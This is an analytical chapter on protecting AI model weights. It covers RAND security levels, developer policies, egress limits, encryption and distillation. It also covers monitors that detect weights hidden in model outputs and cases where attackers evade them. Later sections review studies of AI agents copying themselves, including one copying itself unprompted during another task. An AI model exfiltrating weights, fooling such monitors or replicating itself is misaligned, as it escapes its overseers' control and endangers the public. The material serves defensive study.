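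Only one person has to remove a safeguard, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. A developer should therefore compare the resources needed to remove a safeguard with those of the most capable person likely to share the result, rather than those of a typical user.

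Making weights harder to modify can prevent accidental damage, deter people with little skill or motivation, and delay others while defences against the misuse improve. It is not enough if a single successful misuse could kill many people and the attacker has the resources to retrain the model. In that case, the developer should base the decision to publish the weights on tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for such tests, but found no sign in public documents that the leading developers of open-weight models were carrying them out comprehensively. Meta, for example, generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

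## Keeping weights from being copied, and making copies useless

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, someone might copy the file, or train a different model to do much the same things without it, and no single safeguard prevents both. Encryption doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, but it can make the copy useless unless the thief finds a way to run it. Neither encryption nor a closed network stops a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

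Theft of the weights does the most damage because, as Google DeepMind (2025) notes, anyone who has them can remove most of the developer's other safeguards. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's security, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 runs behind broader filters, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without Fable 5's filters.

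### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

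| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encryption where practical; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through restricted software; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
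| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

As with the bacteria that depend on a synthetic amino acid, extra layers of security help most if they fail independently. But in practice they often share administrators, suppliers or software.

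RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often attackers break into systems at each level.

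### Where developers say they stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies 11 developers whose published policies cover the security of weights, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. But outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has met the target its policy sets.

Anthropic has published more detail than most. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees, as well as untargeted campaigns by states. It excludes attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, by about ten other groups with comparable resources, and by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. This is close to SL3 for outside attackers but weaker for insiders.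 At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks.

Anthropic has since called for more than that from the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that SL4 appears in the 2026 policy's recommendations for all developers, which are separate from what the company promises to do alone. He argues that a company should try to meet at least the standard it wants everyone to meet. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a separate section for industry-wide recommendations.

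Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the company now applies a "Security Level 2+" to misuse risks. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Neither this level nor Anthropic's 2025 standard is designed to stop a state that makes the company a priority target.

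Outside estimates put the leading developers in the same range. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She noted that the companies do not state this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to nation-states. Work on the highest level, SL5, has only recently moved from goals to requirements, with the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appearing in May 2026. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force building prototypes for SL5, while company security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

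### Isolation

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the outside world. Staff carry data in and out on storage devices, which guards can inspect. A thief on the internet can't reach the weights directly and needs an accomplice, a compromised supplier or physical access. Isolation still doesn't protect the weights completely. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack methods, and lists Iran's nuclear programme among the heavily protected targets that attackers have breached.

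The bigger difficulty is that a commercial model has to answer customers. RAND's SL5 measures make an exception for models in production, and RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only a few kinds of request. Isolation is easier when the users are few and already work inside a closed network. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version for American national security work that runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data. Its users need security clearances and must work from accredited networks. This arrangement weakens oversight, because Anthropic does not currently monitor how people use Claude Gov.

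Anthropic has been testing whether its own research could be done this way. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, early discussions had left the company sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had put little effort into the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap does not report how much productivity the company lost in the tests.

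### Two-person access

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve each request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who steals one employee's password and key still needs the second person's approval.

Suppose a criminal could recruit one employee in a hundred. If the system picked the second person at random, the chance that both people in a pair were recruits would be about one in ten thousand. The protection is much weaker if employees can choose a friend to approve their requests, or if reviewers get so many that they approve them out of habit.

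RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Restricted software can narrow the disagreement, since most researchers need to run experiments on a model but not to read the weights file. Someone who can only send requests and receive results can still misuse the model but cannot easily copy the weights.

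An incident in 2026 shows the difference between misusing a model and stealing its weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors used the models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights.

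### Limiting what can leave

Weights are very large files, and a limit on outgoing data takes advantage of this. The time needed to copy a model over a network is

copy time = size of the model / (outgoing data per second × share that carries weights)

A service running a one-terabyte model might send its customers 20 megabytes of text a second. At four bytes per token, that is about five million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. If all of this data carried weights, a thief would have the whole model after 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If checks limited the share of data carrying hidden weights to 0.1 per cent, the thief would receive only 20 kilobytes of weights a second, and copying the model would take 50 million seconds, or about 19 months.

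A limit on total traffic cannot produce the second figure, because the service has to send its 20 megabytes a second to work. A developer also needs a way to verify that outgoing text is really the model's answers. On a research cluster with no customers, though, a developer could cap all outgoing data at 20 kilobytes a second.

The limit must apply to the service as a whole. A thief who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the file from each, so a limit that looks strict for one server may be far too loose. Thieves can also round the weights first so that they have less data to send. Halving the bits per weight would cut the 19 months to nine and a half, with some loss of quality. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

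Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and called them one of its more experimental controls. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems would find it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed. Work on the limits also helped by requiring staff to find out what data was leaving and why. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others expected them to fail to protect weights and to severely disrupt legitimate work.

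### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by influencing which words the model uses. Simple filters check for strings of numbers or improbable text, but a skilled attacker can avoid producing either. Cryptography can prove that a server ran the right model, but producing the proof is impractically slow, taking hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

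Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a cheaper check. Language models choose tokens at random, but a computer derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. One common method adds a random number gᵢ to the score of each possible token i and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest (scoreᵢ / T + gᵢ)

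T is the temperature setting. The seed determines every gᵢ, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. A trusted machine can therefore take the prompt, the answer and the seed, work out which token should appear at each position, and compare those tokens with the answer. Because the machine already has the whole answer, it can process all the positions at once, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as generating the text.

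Honest servers produce differences too, because rounding on the chips can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Checks therefore have to distinguish rounding errors from deliberate changes, and some hidden data can pass as rounding errors.

Rinberg and colleagues tested open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimated that their method would keep the share of traffic carrying hidden data below 0.5 per cent. A thief with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then need more than 200 days, instead of about one, to copy a one-terabyte model. In the example of the service sending 20 megabytes a second, copying the model would take 116 days at a share of 0.5 per cent.

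The practical problem is false alarms. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² in its abstract but as 10⁻² per cent in its list of contributions, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, a service producing five million tokens a second would get 50,000 false alarms a second at the first rate and 500 at the second, and even 500 is far too many to investigate one by one.

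Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this by combining weak evidence from many answers. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise. A difference is suspicious if the expected token was clearly ahead of the runner-up, so rounding is unlikely to explain it. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts.

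With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a theft raised the share of suspicious answers to one half, the score would typically grow by about two thirds with each answer and pass 200 after 11 answers. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 on honest traffic, however long the monitor runs. The full method averages seven such scores with different definitions of "clearly ahead". It limits the chance of any false alarm to 1 per cent, after allowing for errors in estimating q.

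Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models. Against an attacker who did not know the random numbers, the monitor raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms on honest traffic. Results varied against an attacker who knew the random numbers and could make the changes look more like rounding errors. On Llama-3.2-3B, the monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.036 bits per token but only 46 per cent of those that leaked half as much. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at the highest rate tested, 0.030 bits per token.

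At five million tokens a second, 0.030 bits per token is 19 kilobytes a second, almost exactly the 0.1 per cent in the example. With another model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which made more rounding errors, the attacker went unnoticed in 98 per cent of streams at 0.046 bits per token. That would shorten the 19 months to about 13. But these streams contained only 250 answers, which a busy service handles in moments. Longer monitoring would catch some of the slow leaks, but not those that produce suspicious differences no more often than the monitor's estimate for honest traffic.

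Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an alarm based on the 2025 classification. It went off on nearly all honest streams and never on the less informed attacker's. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence over time, and it was Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues who chose to raise the alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. Their own guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the software stay similar to those used to estimate q. They also drew the 1,000 streams from a small pool of recorded answers, so their own method's lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than a thousand separate trials would be.

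By October 2026, Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, had built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all token traffic between its internal systems. The signatures have so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not published how much hidden data the prototype would let through.

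These checks protect large files much better than small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long article. A developer that relies on encryption must therefore keep the key away from the server that generates the answers.

### Encrypted weights and approved chips

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key, and a 256-bit key is too long to guess. But ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit between machines, because a chip must decrypt them before it can calculate with them. At that point, anyone who controls the machine may be able to read them from its memory.

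Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside protected memory that the machine's administrator cannot read, and the developer releases the key only to such a processor:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. A machine that needs to run the model sends an attestation, signed by its chip, of the hardware and software it is using.
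3. The key server compares this with a list of approved chips and programs. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model there.

An employee of a cloud company could copy the encrypted file from a disk but could not run the model from it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not ready for production.

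The list of approved programs is as sensitive as the key. If an attacker can add a program that prints out the weights, the key server will release the key to that program. An approved program with a security flaw is just as dangerous. The list therefore needs the same change control as the model.

The arrangement's security also depends on the chip. Researchers have repeatedly published ways to extract secrets from trusted hardware, many of which require physical access to the machine. Trusted hardware therefore protects better against remote hackers and dishonest administrators than against someone who owns the machine and can open it in a laboratory. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, but others remain until customers replace the chips.

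An attacker may also need to extract the signing key from only one approved chip. With that key, an ordinary computer might be able to pose as the chip and receive the key to the weights. Encrypting every customer's copy with a different key does not solve this, because all the copies contain the same weights. Once one copy leaks in readable form, encrypting the others no longer protects the weights. A developer can limit the risk by supplying chips only to known locations and by refusing keys to any chip that has gone missing.

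### Models locked to a chip

A developer can also lock a model to particular chips by changing the calculation itself. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and that K is a secret matrix that rearranges the input. The developer can distribute W′ = WK⁻¹ in place of W. A chip that contains K computes

W′(Kx) = WK⁻¹Kx = Wx

which is the correct answer. Any other chip computes W′x, which is nonsense, and over many layers the errors make the output useless. This costs less than decrypting everything, but it gives an attacker more to work with, because the distributed numbers are still real weights in the wrong order. Someone with suitable data might retrain the model until it works again, or compare it with a related model whose weights are public. Users of the chatbot DialoGPT got round its missing code in a similar way.

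The HC1 has Llama's weights built into its circuits, so there is no file to copy from a disk. A thief who steals a chip gets one working copy of the model. To make more, the thief would have to read billions of values out of the circuit with a microscope or get the chip to output them. This could be an advantage for a model that has to run on a customer's premises or in a vehicle. It doesn't protect Llama itself, because Meta has published the weights.

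### Permissions that expire

A stolen machine with an approved chip might keep running a locked model indefinitely. To prevent this, a developer can issue signed permissions that expire. The chip checks each permission's signature and date, and stops running the model if it doesn't receive a new one in time. Merkle's broadcast architecture has a similar effect, since its machines stop when a central signal stops.

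Short permissions limit the damage from theft. If each one lasts a week and a thief takes the machine at a random moment, the model runs for another three and a half days on average. But short permissions make honest customers more dependent on the developer. A network failure or a bankruptcy could stop every copy within a week, which would be unacceptable for a hospital or a power company. A monthly permission makes such stoppages less likely but gives the thief about 15 days on average.

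The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. It could count tokens instead, so that a permission covers a billion tokens and then runs out. The count must survive a loss of power, or the owner could reset it by pulling the plug.

Expiry also partly solves the problem of recall. A developer that discovers a fault can stop renewing permissions instead of finding every copy. This does not stop someone who has extracted the weights in readable form, who can run them on ordinary hardware that does not check for permission.

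### Copying abilities without the file

Distillation requires only the model's answers. The copier collects prompts and answers from the original (the teacher), then trains another model (the student) to make those answers more probable. The student's training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(token | the text before it)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. If the provider also reveals the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens, the student can learn more from each answer. Providers can withhold these probabilities, and many also show only a summary of the model's reasoning.

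The student is a different model, often with a different architecture, so neither its hash nor its weights resemble the teacher's. It also learns only what the collected answers show. Hintze's small student, trained from scratch, lost most of its teacher's performance. A company that already has a strong model has a much easier task because it needs answers only where that model is behind.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for each company: over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax,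 mostly about coding and tool use; 3.4 million for Moonshot; and 150,000 for DeepSeek, which sought examples of reasoning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that the accusation added to American concern that Chinese companies were gaining an unfair advantage.

These numbers are Anthropic's own, and they measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute in a long-running debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". The accusation of fraud is based on the false accounts and broken terms rather than the training method.

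Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have to be very strict to help. At 100 exchanges per account, collecting sixteen million would take 160,000 accounts, but honest customers would quickly reach the limit too. Buying the answers is also cheap compared with developing a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, all sixteen million exchanges would cost $240,000.

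Providers can defend better by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts, and by verifying who their customers are. Researchers have also proposed altering the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from them, but large alterations make the answers worse for everyone. RAND included limits on use per account at SL3. It left out some technical defences because there was little evidence for them, and its experts agreed that it was very uncertain how well AI-specific measures work. To test a defence, researchers could train one student on answers collected with the defence in place and another on answers collected without it, then compare their abilities. Counting blocked accounts does not show how well a defence works, because the copier may have opened others.

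### How much time a barrier buys

Someone who wants a model's abilities can steal it, distil it or wait for someone else to publish a comparable one. The delay that a barrier around the weights achieves is therefore

delay = min(time to steal, time to distil, time until an open-weight model catches up)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This limits how long secrecy is useful against anyone who would accept an equally capable open model. In the earlier example, checks that held the hidden share to 0.5 per cent made a thief spend 116 days, or just under four months, copying the model. Tightening them to 0.1 per cent would extend the theft to 19 months, but the thief could have downloaded an equivalent model more than a year before finishing.

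The four-month lag is an average across general abilities, and a particular dangerous ability may take longer to appear in open models, especially if their developers filter the training data. The lag may also depend on how well closed models are protected. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most leading Chinese models are open-weight. If such models improve partly by distilling closed ones, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag. A successful theft could end it immediately if the thief published the weights.

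The benefit continues after the first four months. A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could take each new model as it appeared, while a thief without that access would stay about four months behind for as long as the lag lasts. The value of this delay depends on how fast models are improving and on what defenders do in the meantime. When tests showed that Mythos 5 was much better than earlier models at attacking software, Anthropic delayed its general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. Four months is enough to repair many known flaws in programs that update automatically, but hospitals and factories often run equipment that takes years to replace.

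## Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Thieves or rivals might copy an AI system, and an agent that can run programs might also try to copy itself (autonomous replication). Securing the weights cannot prevent this if the agent is built on an open-weight model, because anyone, including the agent, can download them. But a copy needs more than weights to run and keep running.

### What a working copy needs

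A copy needs weights, computing power, a place to run and a way to keep running after it is discovered. An agent that calls a hosted model, as Ada does, has no weights to copy, and if it started more agents, the provider could cut them off.

A copy needs computing power, meaning enough memory to hold the model's weights and fast enough chips to make it useful. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up more than five terabytes, so such models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them. A model with a few billion parameters can run on a laptop.

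A place to run is a machine where the agent can install and start software. The agent could rent one, which takes money and often proof of identity, or take over somebody else's. A security camera with no password may be a place to run, but it has very little computing power. A well-guarded data centre has plenty but blocks unauthorised users.

To survive discovery, a copy has to resist removal, or at least make another copy first. Ordinary thefts of computing power suggest how long discovery and removal can take. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, criminals who stole companies' cloud computing and AI quotas in 2026 ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day. The worst losses reached $1 million before the victims had cleaned up, which would take ten days at $100,000 a day.

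### Tests with everything provided

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the simplest case, in which a system already has its weights, a suitable machine and permission to use both. They built agents on two open-weight models and told each to replicate itself on the computer where it was running. A trial succeeded only if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end and nobody had helped. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five.

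These rates are rough because there were so few trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen and 24 to 76 per cent for Llama. Some of the failures were elementary. In three trials Llama did not work out what copying itself involved, and in another failed trial an agent shut down the model it was running on.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The computer had eight powerful Nvidia chips, enough for two full copies, and the agent's working folder contained everything it needed to copy. Nobody tried to stop it. A system administrator could do the same job with a short script, so the trials mainly tested whether a model could work out the steps. The result was still informative because OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models could not complete key parts of the process.

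In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The agents now had to copy themselves onto a simulated second machine they could access. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, succeeded.

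Some of the other 21 models may also be able to copy themselves, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. The link with general ability suggests that developers would find it hard to leave this skill out of a model that is good at computer work.

In most of the trials, the agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to. Pan and colleagues also saw a system copy itself during another task without being explicitly told to. They designed the scenario to look for this behaviour, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

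### Testing the steps separately

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, instead tested the requirements one at a time. Black, Stickland and colleagues developed its benchmark, RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a copy on a machine and keeping it running for a long time. Because the tasks are separate, an agent that fails one can still attempt the next, which it could not do in a real replication attempt.

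The models consistently did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks on a measure that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of its attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

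AI models' success rates in AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent over two years. The tests cover separate components of replication, so a current model would not necessarily complete the whole process in 60 per cent of attempts. AISI does not claim that even success on every component would guarantee replication. If replication took eight independent steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all eight in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts. Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, but it would be zero if any step were beyond the model's ability.

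### Tests that include a break-in

Two studies in 2026 combined the steps and required the agent to break into its target. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Palisade Research, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of an open-weight model on a deliberately vulnerable machine in 81 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, while the most successful open-weight model copied itself in 33 per cent. In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported that an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) reached an average of 61.8 per cent of the 33 deliberately vulnerable machines on an isolated network, although copies on weak machines relied on stronger ones to run the model.

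Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the Palisade result was probably the first of its kind, but expected it to look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes across the network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. As of May 2026, he knew of no case outside a laboratory.

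In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so much hardware. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

The objection about file size is strongest for large models on monitored office networks. It is weaker in data centres that run AI, which routinely move files of 100 gigabytes, and for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up four gigabytes, about as much as a film. Replication by small models therefore deserves separate attention, even though they are less capable.

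### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. They tested different parts of the problem in separate experiments, and a small model did not copy itself from one household device to another in any of them.

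In one experiment on computing power, researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a thousand-token answer would take 43 minutes. The researchers owned the boxes and set up the model themselves, so the test involved no break-in and no copying by an AI system.

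In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, was able to set up a model on eight of nine types of unfamiliar machine. When each copy left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones. According to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026), letting a small model consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not identify what to ask.

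The researchers tested the agent's ability to spread on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. They left the devices without a password and told the agent to spread. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, from which it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. It was therefore not copying itself, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

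According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Zhou and Freeman called the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were trivial to get into. The models that can manage the whole sequence are currently too large for the devices, and the models that fit make too many mistakes.

Copying would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman estimated that setting up one new copy on the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4. They also considered a network the size of Kimwolf, a group of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them Android television boxes. Such a network could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, but their combined output would match that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, renting those chips would cost $160 an hour.

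Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take agents a combined total of around 6,300 years of work, even at the fastest speed, though the copies would work at the same time. If the number of infected devices doubled every five days, going from one to two million would take about 15 weeks. That is a lower limit for that doubling time because it assumes an endless supply of vulnerable devices and no removals.

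### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought that small replicators might be possible soon after. They based the date on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general tests. Infobae notes that they called the index only a rough indicator for this purpose. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's general score and still be worse at long sequences of computer work. Matching GLM-5.2 on this task would also only mean matching a result on devices without passwords.

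Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the headline claim, Nolan reports. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the technical paper interesting but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells closed models and the study presents open weights as a source of danger. That interest is a reason to replicate the tests independently, but it does not invalidate the measurements.

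Specialists interviewed for Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* were more willing to accept that AI is moving toward self-replication. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, would have expected it to become a serious concern around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but disputes that Anthropic demonstrated one. He does not regard the process as full propagation because the model was divided among several devices. He thinks AI will mainly reduce the human work needed to adapt malicious software to new devices.

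According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, a Google report of 17 November 2026 described a system that identified weaknesses in websites and attacked them "without a human in the loop", which Google's researchers had not seen before. The system ran on a server and used several language models, some of them on the operator's own computers. This is evidence of autonomous attacks outside the laboratory, but not of a model copying itself. Google also observed that such tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which would make copies easier to discover and less likely to survive.

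### When a line of copies dies out

None of these tests can show whether an escaped system would continue to spread, because nobody was trying to remove the copies. What matters is m, the average number of working copies that each copy leaves before someone removes it (the R of the earlier example of an imperfect barrier). As in that example, a line with m below 1 dies out. The founder leaves m copies on average, these leave m² between them, and so on, so the average total, including the founder, is

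1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives 5 copies at m = 0.8 and 20 at m = 0.95. If m is above 1, the number tends to grow until the copies run out of suitable machines or people get better at removing them.

Even if every line dies out, some copies will always be running if new ones keep escaping. Suppose that e new copies escape in each generation. The number of copies, N, settles where the new escapes replace the losses:

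N = mN + e, so N = e/(1 − m)

With two escapes per generation and m = 0.8, about 10 copies persist. Either halving the escapes or lowering m to 0.6 reduces this to 5. Small changes in m have a larger effect close to the threshold. For example, lowering m from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the number of copies from 40 to 20.

The value of m depends on a race between copying and removal. Suppose a copy sets up one successor at a time and runs the same risk of removal every hour. Let s be its chance of lasting long enough to finish one successor. Its chance of finishing two is then s², of finishing three is s³, and so on, which gives

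m = s + s² + s³ + … = s/(1 − s)

This is below 1 whenever s is below one half. Under these assumptions, defenders will eventually eliminate a line if they remove more than half of the copies before each finishes its first successor.

Mirai offers a rough idea of how fast removal can be. It was a network of hijacked household devices that knocked Amazon, Reddit and other sites offline for many users in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notification. If a constant share of the remaining infections disappeared each day, half would be gone in 3.8 days with quarantine and in 7.2 days without notification.

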